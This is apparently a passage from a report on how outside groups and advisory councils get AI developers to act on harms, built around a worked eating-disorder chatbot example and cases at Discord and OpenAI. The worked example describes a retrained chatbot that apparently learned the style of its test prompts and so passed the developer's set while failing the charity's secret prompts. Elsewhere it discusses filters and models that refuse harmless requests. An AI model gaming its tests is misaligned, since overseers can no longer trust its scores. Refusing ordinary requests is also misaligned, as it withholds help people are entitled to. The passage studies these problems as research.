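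Staff from both sides then write a one-sentence failure statement: "When a user shows signs of an eating disorder and asks for help to eat less, the chatbot supplies a plan." Eight callers also said the chatbot had praised them for losing weight, which the statement leaves out. The two sides rate the severity 4 out of 5, because a harmful answer could put someone in hospital.

The charity works with clinicians to write ten prompts based on each account, 400 in all. It gives the developer five prompts from each account, chosen at random, and keeps the other 200 secret. It splits 200 harmless prompts, such as one from a parent planning school lunches, in the same way, giving the developer 100 as controls. Clinicians also write a scoring guide for deciding which answers are harmful.

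On the first run, the chatbot gives harmful answers to 60 of the 200 test prompts, or 30%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), about ±6 percentage points. This assumes that the prompts are independent, which is optimistic because each group of five comes from the same caller's story. If answers within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the margin grows to about ±8.5 points. The 30% is the rate of harmful answers to prompts that clinicians wrote to be risky, not the rate across all conversations about food.

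The developer names a manager who is responsible for getting the problem resolved. Hollanek and colleagues quote Shane Jones, a former Microsoft engineering lead, complaining that he knew of no system there for tracking a responsible-AI issue from first report to resolution. Without an owner, even a well-documented failure can go unresolved and be forgotten as staff change jobs.

The owner can add a rule to the chatbot's instructions, add training data or install a filter. Filters are quick but tend to block too much. Before choosing, both sides agree that the chatbot can be released only if it gives harmful answers to at most 5% of the test prompts and refuses at most 8 of the 100 harmless ones, compared with 3 for the current model.

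The developer first tries a filter. It cuts harmful answers to 2%, but it fails because the chatbot now refuses 27 of the harmless prompts, including the school lunches. The developer then retrains the model on new examples. On the prompts the developer was given, harmful answers fall to 3%, with 5 refusals of harmless prompts. But when the charity runs its secret prompts on the retrained model, 18 of the 200 answers (9%) are harmful, so the model fails again. It has apparently learned to recognise the style of the prompts the developer had.

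After another round of training with more varied examples, the charity writes a new set of test prompts, because the developer's servers have processed the old one. The model gives 8 harmful answers out of 200 (4%), refuses 6 of 100 new harmless prompts, and passes. The true failure rate could still be from about 2% to 8%. To be 95% confident that it was below 5%, the charity would have to allow no more than 4 failures in 200.

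The developer sends the charity a written reply with the results, the model version, the change it made and the requests it turned down. It says, for example, that it has not yet tested for praise of weight loss, and gives a date for doing so. It also agrees to rerun the test before each new release.

Something can go missing at every stage, and the person doing the translating is often badly placed to notice.

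| Translation | What can get lost | Who should check |
|---|---|---|
| Calls into 40 accounts | People who never ring a helpline | People with lived experience whom the charity finds elsewhere |
| Accounts into one sentence | Details that don't fit, such as the praise | The counsellors who took the calls |
| Harm into a severity rating | The worst cases, behind a single number | A clinician with no tie to the developer |
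| Accounts into prompts | Slang, other languages, harm that builds up over a long conversation | Former patients, including speakers of other languages |
| Answers into "harmful" or "safe" | A warning followed by dangerous advice may pass as safe | A second clinician who doesn't know which model version wrote the answer |
| Scores into a release bar | The people who still get a harmful answer | The executive who approves the bar, with the charity's objections on record |
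| Fix into a retest | Failures outside the wording the model trained on | The charity, with its secret prompts |
| Results into a reply | Requests that the developer turned down | The charity, before either side publishes |

Setting the release bar is the most uncomfortable decision, and an engineer shouldn't have to make it alone. If 10,000 people a week asked questions like those in the test, a 5% failure rate would mean 500 harmful answers a week.

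### A real test of chatbots on eating disorders

Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) did something close to the first half of this exercise in *Food Noise & False Safety*. They made 11,712 prompts by combining contexts, such as a user disclosing anorexia, with requests, such as asking permission to eat a food. They ran the prompts on three small open models, and a co-author who is a clinician specialising in eating disorders rated 268 of the answers.

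Even when neither the context nor the request suggested any risk, the clinician judged 32% of Gemma's advice unsafe, 30% of Llama's and 4% of Qwen's. In the full set of answers to such prompts, only Gemma ever refused, so a developer that counted refusals would have ranked it safest. Each percentage is based on only about 23 answers, though, and the two higher figures have a margin of error of roughly ±19 points, which is a good reason to collect 200 answers.

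The results also support some of the checks in the table. Some answers opened with a warning and then gave the advice anyway. Answers seemed less protective when the prompt named a lesser-known disorder, and Qwen complied far more often when the user claimed professional authority. The clinician rated every full refusal as safe, but the experts the team consulted cautioned that a good answer also needs empathy, so a model that refuses everything would not be a success. The team did not use prompts from real users or test any paid chatbots, and the study ended at the baseline, with no developer committed to a fix.

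### Advice without power

The best-known objection to this kind of work comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which ranks American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes on eight rungs by how much power residents had over the result. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials set out to win people over or "cure" them. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people can speak but officials keep the right to decide. Residents gain real power only at partnership, where they can negotiate, and gain more through delegated power and citizen control.

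The charity's rung in the worked example depends on whether the developer has promised in writing not to release the model after a failed retest. With that promise, the two are partners on that one question. Without it, the charity is at placation, however good its prompts are. An advisory council whose advice isn't binding can't get above placation.

Arnstein accepted that consultation could be a legitimate step, and one of her cases shows why. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that the shops also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Consultation worked because the planners lacked information and had no reason to resist once they had it. It works much less well when a company understands the harm and prefers the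 cheaper product. A charity deciding how much power to demand should therefore ask whether the developer lacks information or has a conflicting interest.

There is also an argument against giving outside groups too much power. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues argue in *Power to the People?* (2022) that participation organised by private bodies cannot replace democratic politics. The eating-disorder charity is unelected, and it would be strange to give it a veto over a product that millions of people use for other things.

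Critics have proposed narrower powers that partly address this point. *The urban right to AI* (2026) calls for audit rights and triggers that pause a system. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls for paid community bodies with authority over testing priorities and deployment thresholds in high-risk uses. Mushkani would let an authorised community representative request a pause in one function until it passes an agreed test. The pause would bind only an organisation that had accepted the scheme, and Mushkani has not yet tried the scheme in a live public service. There is little practical experience with the upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis that applied the ladder to recent research on participation in AI and found that most projects informed or consulted people.

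### Participation as publicity

Safetywashing is a danger in consultations too. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". Arnstein had seen the same thing in citizen committees that served mainly as letterheads, which officials brought out to promote a plan. In the worked example, the developer could truthfully announce, the day after the failed retest, that it had "worked with eating-disorder experts".

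The charity can protect itself by agreeing terms with the developer before it hands over any prompts. The terms should cover when the developer may use the charity's name, whether the charity may publish the results, and what it may say if it ends the collaboration. The developer's motive then matters less, because a 4% failure rate is the same whether or not the developer is sincere, and a developer that wants good publicity has a reason to make visible changes.

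Good terms don't resolve the deeper version of the complaint, made in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024), that companies ask people to improve a design but don't let them set the agenda. The charity in the example helped to repair one fault, but nobody asked whether the chatbot should give diet advice at all. A charity that thinks the chatbot shouldn't has to say so at the start, while the two sides are still settling the purpose.

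### Unpaid work

By the end of the example, the charity and its clinicians have written 900 prompts. At ten minutes each, that is 150 hours of skilled work, not counting the time to grade the answers, and it improves a commercial product. Sloane and colleagues argue that companies should recognise this kind of participation as work, ask for consent and offer compensation. Arnstein's older article includes a similar complaint from a woman who said the person surveying her earned $3 an hour while her own washing went undone.

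According to *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026), the Mozilla Data Collective already has a feature that lets communities receive money for their data. Mushkani proposes credits that contributors would earn again whenever their test catches a fault in a later version of a system, but warns that people might submit poor tests just to earn them.

Paying a charity raises the same worry about independence as paying an evaluator. A fixed fee, agreed in advance and owed whatever the result, would make it easier for the charity to report that the model failed.

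### Who speaks for the people affected

Any invitation leaves some people out, and Birhane and colleagues point out that these are usually the worst-off, such as people with low literacy, little free time or no connection to the right networks. They add that the word "community" can hide differences of power within a group. Arnstein acknowledged a similar problem with her own ladder, which presents officials and residents as two unified blocs although both contained rival interests.

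ECNL and SocietyInside allow representative organisations, researchers and carers to act as proxies who can describe a group's experience without belonging to it. They acknowledge that proxies are removed from that experience. On their map of outside stakeholders, they place advocacy organisations with investors and think tanks, among those with a lot of influence and little direct exposure to harm.

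People with eating disorders may disagree with one another. A flat refusal from an AI model might protect one person but shame another into hiding the problem. The toolkit that Hollanek and colleagues describe has teams ask how their process will allow for disagreement, and whether participants could decline to take part without harm to themselves or their communities.

How much this objection matters depends on what the charity is claiming. The charity needs no mandate to report that a chatbot gave 40 people dangerous advice, because the developer can check the report itself. The objection matters more when the charity wants to set the cap on refusals, because a stricter model protects some users but is less useful to others. The charity has useful evidence about that trade-off but no special authority to settle it, so the developer should hear from several groups and publish where they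 disagreed.

### Whether a general-purpose model has a community

Public participation developed around projects where it was clear who would be affected, such as a housing scheme or a workplace computer system, but a general-purpose model could affect almost anyone. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) reviews how developers have sought public input on such models, including through paid raters who compare answers, public votes on rules and outside experts who try to provoke failures. Most of these efforts gave participants little power. The paper attributes this to a "participatory ceiling", which exists because companies answer to shareholders and have little incentive to share control, and because a model meant for every purpose gives people nothing specific to discuss.

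In one exercise, Anthropic had about 1,000 American adults vote on principles for its model, and staff kept those with wide agreement and dropped the more divisive ones. Suresh and colleagues doubt that asking such abstract questions makes good use of what people know. A teacher may have no particular insight into whether a model should value respect above clarity, but can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom.

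The paper proposes adding a "subfloor" between the general model and the finished product. Nonprofits, patient groups or unions would maintain shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as health care or journalism. For eating disorders, several charities and clinics could maintain one set of prompts and one scoring guide for any developer to test against. This would spread the 150 hours of work across many products, and a coalition would be harder to ignore than a single charity. But the paper's own examples are hypothetical, and the scheme still depends on the companies that make the underlying models responding to what the subfloor groups find.

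A model with no single community still fails in particular ways, and each failure harms particular people. The 40 callers were easy to identify because they knew something had gone wrong and called. If a model ranked a job applicant lower because of her name, she would not know it and would have no reason to call.

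## What surveys and interviews show about practice inside companies

Researchers use the term "affected non-users" for people such as job applicants ranked by a model they never chose to use. A company that consults only its users will not hear from them. Kallina and colleagues asked 130 AI practitioners whom their system affected and whom they had involved in developing it.

| Group | Practitioners who expected their system to affect it | Practitioners who involved it | Share who involved it among those expecting an effect |
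|---|---|---|---|
| Typical end-users | 75% | 58% | 62% |
| Affected non-users | 32% | 11% | 14% |
| General public | 28% | 4% | 8% |

Even among practitioners who believed their system affected the general public, only about one in twelve had involved the public at all.

### Why companies involve people

Before running the survey, Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and rights groups such as Amnesty International, to find out what involvement should achieve. Of these organisations, 26 wanted to give affected people more power over decisions, and 26 wanted developers to understand the setting in which people would use a system. Better anticipation of risks was a goal for 22, public understanding and trust for 16, and outside scrutiny for 15.

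The practitioners had different priorities. Each described one system they had worked on. Their most common reasons for involving people were to understand people's needs (58%) or concerns (52%), make the system easier to use (48%) and meet customers' expectations (41%). Only 11% wanted to give a say to the people their system affected. Just 28% mentioned legal requirements, but those who did ranked them as the second most important reason.

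Companies also tended to involve outsiders late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which usually happen after a company has decided what the product is for. Of the ten practitioners who also gave interviews, eight said most outside involvement came at later stages. None had chosen a system's purpose with its users or others it would affect, and nearly all said that their own or a client's managers had set it.

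Kallina and colleagues conclude that companies involve the people who matter to them commercially. Companies listen to users and customers because these groups determine whether a product sells, and to lawyers because breaking the law is expensive. The developers, executives and lawyers who usually decide whom to involve have no obvious professional reason to seek out a passer-by.

The figures support that conclusion, but the study also makes a stronger claim, that whether a system affected a group had no bearing on whether the company involved that group. The researchers base this on tests that found no significant difference, but the numbers were so small that the tests could easily have missed a real one. Three of the 37 practitioners who expected an effect on the public had involved the public, compared with two of the other 93.

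Regulation seems to bring legal and compliance teams into more projects, and it might also bring in more of the people affected. In regulated industries, 17% of practitioners had involved affected non-users, against 5% elsewhere, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making 15 comparisons. The difference that remained significant was in the involvement of legal and compliance teams, which took part in 59% of projects in regulated industries and 29% of the others.

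Respondents were asked about a real system, which makes their answers more credible than answers about attitudes, but the answers are still self-reported. Prolific, the paid survey panel, supplied 99 of the 130 respondents. The researchers could not filter for AI practitioners directly, so they filtered for related skills and asked about experience. A quarter of the respondents had worked on AI for less than a year. About two-thirds of the systems were for use inside an organisation, which may have less reason to consult the public about them.

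The invitation also mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who care about it, so typical practice could be worse than these figures suggest.

### What interviews add

Interviews have given a somewhat closer view of the large developers than the survey did. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with nine practitioners at commercial AI companies and three outside experts. Most could list ways of involving the public, but few could describe using one. They most often mentioned asking outside specialists about a product's design. The interviews ran from September 2022 to January 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT partway through, so they mostly describe the industry before chatbots became a mass product.

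Practice has become more organised since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's usual name for work on fairness, safety and related concerns. Many companies now have staff whose job is to do this work. Some teams keep internal databases of failures that users report. Some also work with customer service and trust and safety staff to bring those reports into formal audits.

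Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies mention companies giving this work lower priority than other AI development. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research and may have a reason to stress the industry's progress, which makes their finding about priorities more convincing. But the figure is a count of studies, so it doesn't show what share of companies have this problem.

Most studies in the review concern older systems that classify or predict. Deng and colleagues call for research at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in particular, where speed and high stakes may create different problems. Outsiders know much more about responsible AI staff at ordinary technology companies than about the people who apply safety frameworks at the largest developers.

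### Where a concern stalls

Groves and colleagues found that many companies, unlike the developer in the eating-disorder example, had nobody in charge of work with the public. They describe this work as "atomised". Projects arose in response to particular design problems and had no clear leader, and overworked staff had no time to find colleagues who had tried something similar.

Having a team in charge of responsible AI (RAI) doesn't guarantee that other staff will cooperate. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a study in which researchers sat in on meetings at a technology organisation in 2023. They intended to improve its RAI templates, checklists and audits, but found that the more pressing problem was staff who felt no connection to these processes or resisted them. The researchers studied only one organisation, though they heard similar stories from colleagues elsewhere.

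It is even harder to tell who is responsible when one company builds a product on another's model. Deng and colleagues explain that the model's developer may not have access to the product maker's user data, and the product maker may not know how the developer designed the model. If a charity complains about a companion app, each company could therefore truthfully reply that it lacks some of the evidence.

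Some concerns reach the right team, but the team has no way to measure them. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners had difficulty assessing emotional manipulation and inappropriate tone with existing tools, which mostly suit systems that sort things into categories. The practitioners wanted tests that score whole conversations. Without such tests, a team can't show that it has reduced the problem, so it has trouble justifying the work to a manager who tracks numbers.

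A company can also have a metric that is too narrow. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming (trying to provoke an AI system into harmful behaviour). Ten worked at technology companies and most of the others at universities. One interviewee oversaw a system that wrote comments on social media posts. His team checked it against an assigned list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond the list, so they would not have considered a harm that involved none of those words.

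Lack of time is the obstacle outside groups can do least about. Eleven of the interviewees said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before public release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design is expensive and delays the launch. Practitioners in several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed said short deadlines had left them time for only superficial checks for bias. If a charity sends its evidence a week before release, the developer would have to delay the release to act on it.

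Conflicts with revenue are easier to recognise. One practitioner who had found serious risks for a vulnerable group told Kallina and colleagues that managers focused on the company's reputation and would "do a bit" if bad press threatened its numbers. An engineer at an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant on AI safety. The engineer reasoned that regulators would probably go after the worst offender, and that being the safest would mean a poorer experience for customers.

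Commercial pressure can also help a concern gain support inside a company. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once staff could show that customers wanted it. An outside group that makes no progress with a developer might therefore do better by persuading one of the developer's large customers, such as a hospital or a school system, to raise the same concern.

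The last obstacle is that some managers want different findings. Seven of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed said consultation results could conflict with what managers or co-workers already believed. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". A practitioner in the study by Groves and colleagues recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

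Some of the Chinese red teamers had similar experiences. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. In another, testers broke into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. Managers at first thought the testers' fake disaster stories might promote the product on social media, but later ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

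Each of these accounts comes from one person, so they can't show how often managers interfere. But they come from three separate studies of different companies, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to one workplace.

### Systems that companies gave up

The most drastic request an outside group can make is that a company not build a system, or that it stop using one. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied when companies and public bodies decide to do either. They first reviewed about 160 sources and sorted the possible reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, technical problems, organisational dynamics, limited resources and legal concerns. They then looked for these reasons in two sets of real cases.

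The first set consists of 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents. Feedback contributed to the decision to abandon about half of them (48 in the study's text, 45 in its table). This feedback was usually a backlash on social media, criticism from rights and privacy groups, or investigative journalism. By then the harm had often begun, since 85% of the systems were already in use.

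Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects. Many of these never reached the public. The most common reasons for abandoning them were technical, such as missing data or poor performance, and ethical concerns came up in only a few cases. Feedback against building the system contributed to the decision in five of the 12 cases. In three of these, the feedback came through the organisation's own consultation. In the fourth, users resisted the system, and in the fifth, the team expected objections from other academics.

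The two sets differ partly because of how the researchers found them. An incident database collects systems that people complained about, so complaints are bound to look influential there. It also has little information about budgets or office politics. The practitioners could see those things, but they were few and had volunteered through professional networks. The evidence fits the idea that public campaigns mostly affect released products, while cost and technical difficulty decide what happens to unreleased ones, but it is too thin to establish this.

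Public criticism rarely ends in abandonment. The 91 cases of abandonment make up less than 5% of the database's 2,109 entries, and some organisations brought their systems back. Uber suspended its self-driving vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants and kept the rest. Chappidi and Singh leave such cases out because nobody abandoned the system, but removing a feature that critics object to can still count as uptake if someone can trace the change to those critics.

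Even when a developer withdraws a system, it can be hard to tell whether criticism led to the decision. Critics said that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, spread misinformation. When Stanford took down the public demo, a spokesperson cited hosting costs and inadequate content filters. The second reason fits the critics' complaint, but Stanford's staff could have noticed the problem on their own.

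In five cases in the survey, the organisation went ahead with a system that the practitioner thought it should have dropped. One respondent had warned a client that the system might make things up, but the client wanted a product with AI in it. Most respondents knew of no formal process for deciding whether to build a system. A charity that thinks a chatbot should not give diet advice may therefore find that nobody at the company is responsible for considering this. Chappidi and Singh suggest emphasising costs, such as a possible lawsuit or the money wasted if the company has to withdraw a finished product.

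### The company's difficulties

Companies have some good reasons for limiting outsiders' involvement. Deng and colleagues found that managers were reluctant to show unreleased features to outside users without clear procedures for handling the risks. Privacy rules made it hard for health-care developers to share data even with the clinicians advising them. Privacy laws that restrict the collection of demographic data also made it harder to recruit people from marginalised groups.

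Secrecy about consultation itself is harder to defend. One person told Groves and colleagues that publishing details of a company's methods could give away intellectual property, and others worried about bad publicity. A company that asks outsiders to document a fault also takes a legal risk, because it creates evidence that it knew about it. This risk gives lawyers a reason to be careful about what staff write down, but it doesn't justify leaving the fault in place.

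Some staff hold back because they fear doing consultation badly. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed worried about exploiting participants, and two brought up "participation washing" unprompted. Several felt they lacked the time or training to do deeper consultation well. One interviewee recalled bringing members of the public together to discuss AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company saw no useful result. Another found that product teams got much clearer feedback because they had specific goals for the conversation.

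Sound expert advice can conflict with feedback from users. One team in the study by Ren and colleagues invited psychologists to help build an AI therapy system. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but users found them confusing or unsatisfying when a chatbot delivered them, so the team shortened them. An outside expert might think the company had ignored professional advice, even though the team was responding to users.

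*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) notes that earlier projects in which users looked for faults had trouble combining and interpreting the feedback and getting anyone to act on it. The paper argues that individual reports can reveal a harm, but that a company needs to see them together before it can act. A service charity can help by grouping similar cases before it contacts the developer.

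Reports can be vague even when people try to be precise. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a tool that helps ordinary users examine generative AI and asks them structured questions about what they find. In a trial, 45 people submitted 164 reports. All the practitioners who reviewed the reports found them useful, and one liked the checkboxes showing whether a harm was relevant to the reporter or to someone they knew, because these made a report more credible without asking for more personal details. People checking the reports agreed about 80% of the time that they could understand why the reporter considered the behaviour harmful, but dozens of reports were still hard to interpret. A counsellor writing down a caller's memory of a conversation has much less information to work with than the trial participants had.

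## Case reports of joint projects and advisory councils

The best case reports trace a single piece of advice, starting at the meeting where it was offered and ending with the product it concerned, which a survey can't do.

### ECNL and Discord

In December 2023, ECNL announced that it would test its engagement framework with the chat platform Discord (ECNL, 2023). Discord would lead the pilot, though ECNL called it a "co-creation". The plan was to help Discord's Safety ML team, which builds machine-learning models for moderation. The team was adding large language models to its work on flagging child-safety problems, educating users and moderating their posts.

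By the time the project ended in 2025, it focused mainly on bullying and harassment, especially among teenagers. Neither partner explained the change in its final account. There may have been a good reason, but the change makes the pilot harder to judge against its original aim.

The Mott Foundation and the Omidyar Network funded ECNL's time through grants, according to ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025). Discord paid for travel, venues and catering, and compensated people who took part online. ECNL therefore didn't risk losing a fee by criticising Discord, but it needed Discord's money to run the events as it did.

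The consultations began in June 2024 with technical experts on digital rights at MozFest, a technology festival in Amsterdam. Advocates from the "Global Majority" (roughly, people from outside the West) joined at a gathering in Lisbon in September. In October, specialists in AI and content moderation met at Discord's headquarters in San Francisco to discuss the technical problems. Young people took part online in January and February 2025. The last event was held in February with moderation experts from the Asia-Pacific region at RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Taipei. ECNL describes these five events, while Discord's *Designing safer player spaces with AI* counts six, perhaps because the young people met more than once.

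ECNL's revised framework advises companies to start with the people most affected, but the pilot consulted three groups of experts and advocates before it held its youth consultation.

ECNL dealt with Discord's trust and safety, product policy, legal and engineering teams, and found that this led to more honest conversations about technical limits than meeting only public policy or communications staff would have. This supports the framework's advice to let engineers meet outside groups, although the evidence is one organisation's impression of one company.

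Participants told Discord that its models would need to account for how players talk. Teammates often insult each other for fun, which an outsider might mistake for abuse. Real harassment can also be subtle enough for a model to miss. Teenagers and young adults explained how quickly their language changes and how sarcasm can reverse the meaning of a message. For example, "nice shot, genius" might be a friendly joke or the tenth message in a week of bullying, and a model that processes one message at a time can't distinguish the two.

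It is much less clear what Discord did with this advice. ECNL writes that starting early allowed its input to "influence multiple product areas", but doesn't name them. Discord writes that it is "actively reviewing these findings" to see how they could fit into its Safety by Design process. In that process, staff ask how they will detect harm from each new feature, review it, enforce the rules and measure the results. The teenagers' advice is relevant to at least the first and last of these questions, but Discord doesn't describe a new answer to either.

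In 2024, Discord set up an AI safety workstream in its policy team to bring feedback from users and experts into development early. The workstream may have resulted from the pilot with ECNL, which had the same purpose and began in the same year. But Discord doesn't say that ECNL suggested it, and the company might have agreed to the pilot because it already wanted to get such feedback early.

Neither account therefore gives an example of uptake at Discord that an outsider could trace. The clearest result was ECNL's revision of its own framework. Discord could provide stronger evidence without revealing much about its systems. For example, if teenagers labelled 1,000 messages as banter or bullying, Discord could publish how many its model got wrong before and after retraining.

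ECNL acknowledges some of the pilot's limits. The pilot was not an audit and could only make recommendations, and chores such as arranging gift cards for participants took time away from the discussions. When ECNL published its account in June 2025, it still planned to tell participants about the outcomes and monitor how Discord used their advice.

### Amsterdam's scan bikes

ECNL also tried its framework on Amsterdam's scan bikes, which passers-by can't avoid by closing an account.

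Amsterdam had a written engagement plan, which residents can compare with what the city later did, though the plan alone doesn't prove that anyone followed it. Discord's nearest equivalent is the 2023 announcement, which gives the pilot's aims but lists no decisions that participants could influence. Amsterdam's residents can also vote against the politicians responsible and request documents under Dutch open-government law. Discord's users can do neither, so they depend much more on what the company chooses to publish.

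### Be My Eyes and OpenAI

The effect of outside advice is easier to trace in a 2023 decision about what an AI model could say about people's faces. Be My Eyes runs an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, who describe what the user's phone camera shows. In March 2023 it began working with OpenAI on Be My AI, a tool that used GPT-4 with vision to describe users' photos. Be My Eyes is a company, not a charity, and had a commercial interest in making the tool useful.

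Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the image-description tool between March and early August, according to OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023), and by September the group had grown to 16,000. OpenAI wanted to learn from them how to release the model responsibly. The testers found that the tool sometimes invented details, and they worried that it could make basic mistakes in a confident tone. Such mistakes are especially dangerous for someone who can't check the description against the photo.

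The dispute over faces began when OpenAI restricted the tool's descriptions of people. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, citing the *New York Times*, reported that OpenAI had recently turned off these descriptions and blurred people's faces. The model could recognise some public figures, and OpenAI did not want it used for facial recognition. The company was also concerned about privacy law and biased descriptions.

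Many testers objected. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*, posted on 18 September 2023, Be My Eyes told its users that it shared their frustration. It also distinguished describing a face from identifying its owner. "A woman with grey hair is smiling at you" is a description, while giving her name is an identification. The company accepted that identification raised difficult legal questions, but it wanted blind users to get the information that a sighted person gets by looking around.

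OpenAI's system card makes much the same distinction. It mentions the many comments Be My Eyes had received and quotes a tester who valued descriptions of family members, including some who had died. OpenAI writes that, because of these benefits, it was designing safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe people's faces.

This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI took the complaint into account, because Be My Eyes published it and OpenAI then cited comments from Be My Eyes users when explaining a specific change of plan. But OpenAI was still designing the safeguards, so the card can't show how well they worked. The card records how the company made one decision, and because OpenAI has released many newer models since 2023, it isn't a guide to what ChatGPT will say about a face today.

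Strangers in the background of a blind user's photo also have an interest in what the model says about them. The blind testers could explain what they lost when the model ignored faces, but they couldn't speak for these strangers, so OpenAI had to weigh the strangers' privacy itself.

### OpenAI's Expert Council

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is an advisory council, meant to comment on many decisions rather than help build one product. The company set it up in October 2025 and chose the members, most of them academics who study technology and mental health. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI says the council will advise it and help define healthy interactions with AI, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether it pays the members.

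The headline *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* suggests that the choice of members drew criticism from the start. The article lists Andrew Przybylski, a professor who studies human behaviour and technology, among the members. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six people, down from the original eight, and Przybylski was no longer among them. The page doesn't explain the change, so it isn't evidence that anyone resigned in protest.

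At their first session, the members met the OpenAI teams they would advise. Some had already helped the company informally with parental controls for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, these members advised on which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and their comments affected the tone of those messages.

Another example is Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026. An adult user can name a friend or relative, who must accept the role. If OpenAI's automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this person and suggests ways to start a conversation. Trained staff then review the case, and if they agree the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message without any of the transcript.

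OpenAI says in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) that the council's work informed the feature. It gives similar credit to a network of more than 260 physicians and says it worked closely with the American Psychological Association. A council member praises the feature in the announcement. Because OpenAI credits so many advisers without saying who suggested what, outsiders can't tell whether the council changed the feature or mainly approved of it.

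Advice on parental controls and Trusted Contact helped OpenAI do things it already wanted to do. The council's advice on erotic chats went against the company's plans, so it is a better test of the members' influence.

### The dispute over adult mode

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a post that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults. The post surprised OpenAI's own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. OpenAI planned to release this "adult mode" in December 2025 but later moved the date to early 2026.

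OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January. All eight members opposed it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, another summary of the *Journal*'s report. They warned that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to use the feature. One member pointed to people who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company told the council it intended to go ahead anyway.

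OpenAI's staff could use numbers to check the warning about minors. To keep minors out of erotic chats, the company relied on software that guesses a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI announced the software's wider release on 20 January and said it would help the company treat adults like adults. But the *Journal* reported that at one point the software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million people. Many of them would never look for erotic chats, but even a small fraction who did would be a large number. OpenAI replied that its software met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

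The warning about emotional dependence was harder to check. Staff can identify an age-prediction error once they know a user's real age, but dependence may develop over months and has no agreed cut-off. OpenAI employees had similar worries about compulsive use and chats replacing real relationships, which makes the council's warning more credible but also makes it harder to tell whose warning had an effect.

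In early March, OpenAI postponed adult mode without setting a new date. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company wanted to work on "a higher priority for more users right now", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and personal. The spokesperson said OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time".

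Later that month, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before making a product decision, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). This left open whether adult mode would launch at all, whereas in early March only the timing had been in question.

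ChatGPT's option for adult content still had no launch date in early September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article. OpenAI had not cancelled the option, and ChatGPT still restricted explicit sexual content.

### How much the advice mattered

OpenAI did what the council wanted, but it had several other reasons to stop. Engineers had trouble training the models to write erotica after earlier training had taught them to avoid it. The Next Web reports that when engineers used datasets with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Some investors saw "relatively small upside" and a risk to the company's reputation. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

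The company was also dropping other products. Reuters' *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026) links the decision to a new focus on core products and notes that OpenAI had just cancelled Sora, its video generator. Sora used a lot of computing power for the revenue it brought in. OpenAI might therefore have cut adult mode even if the council had approved of it.

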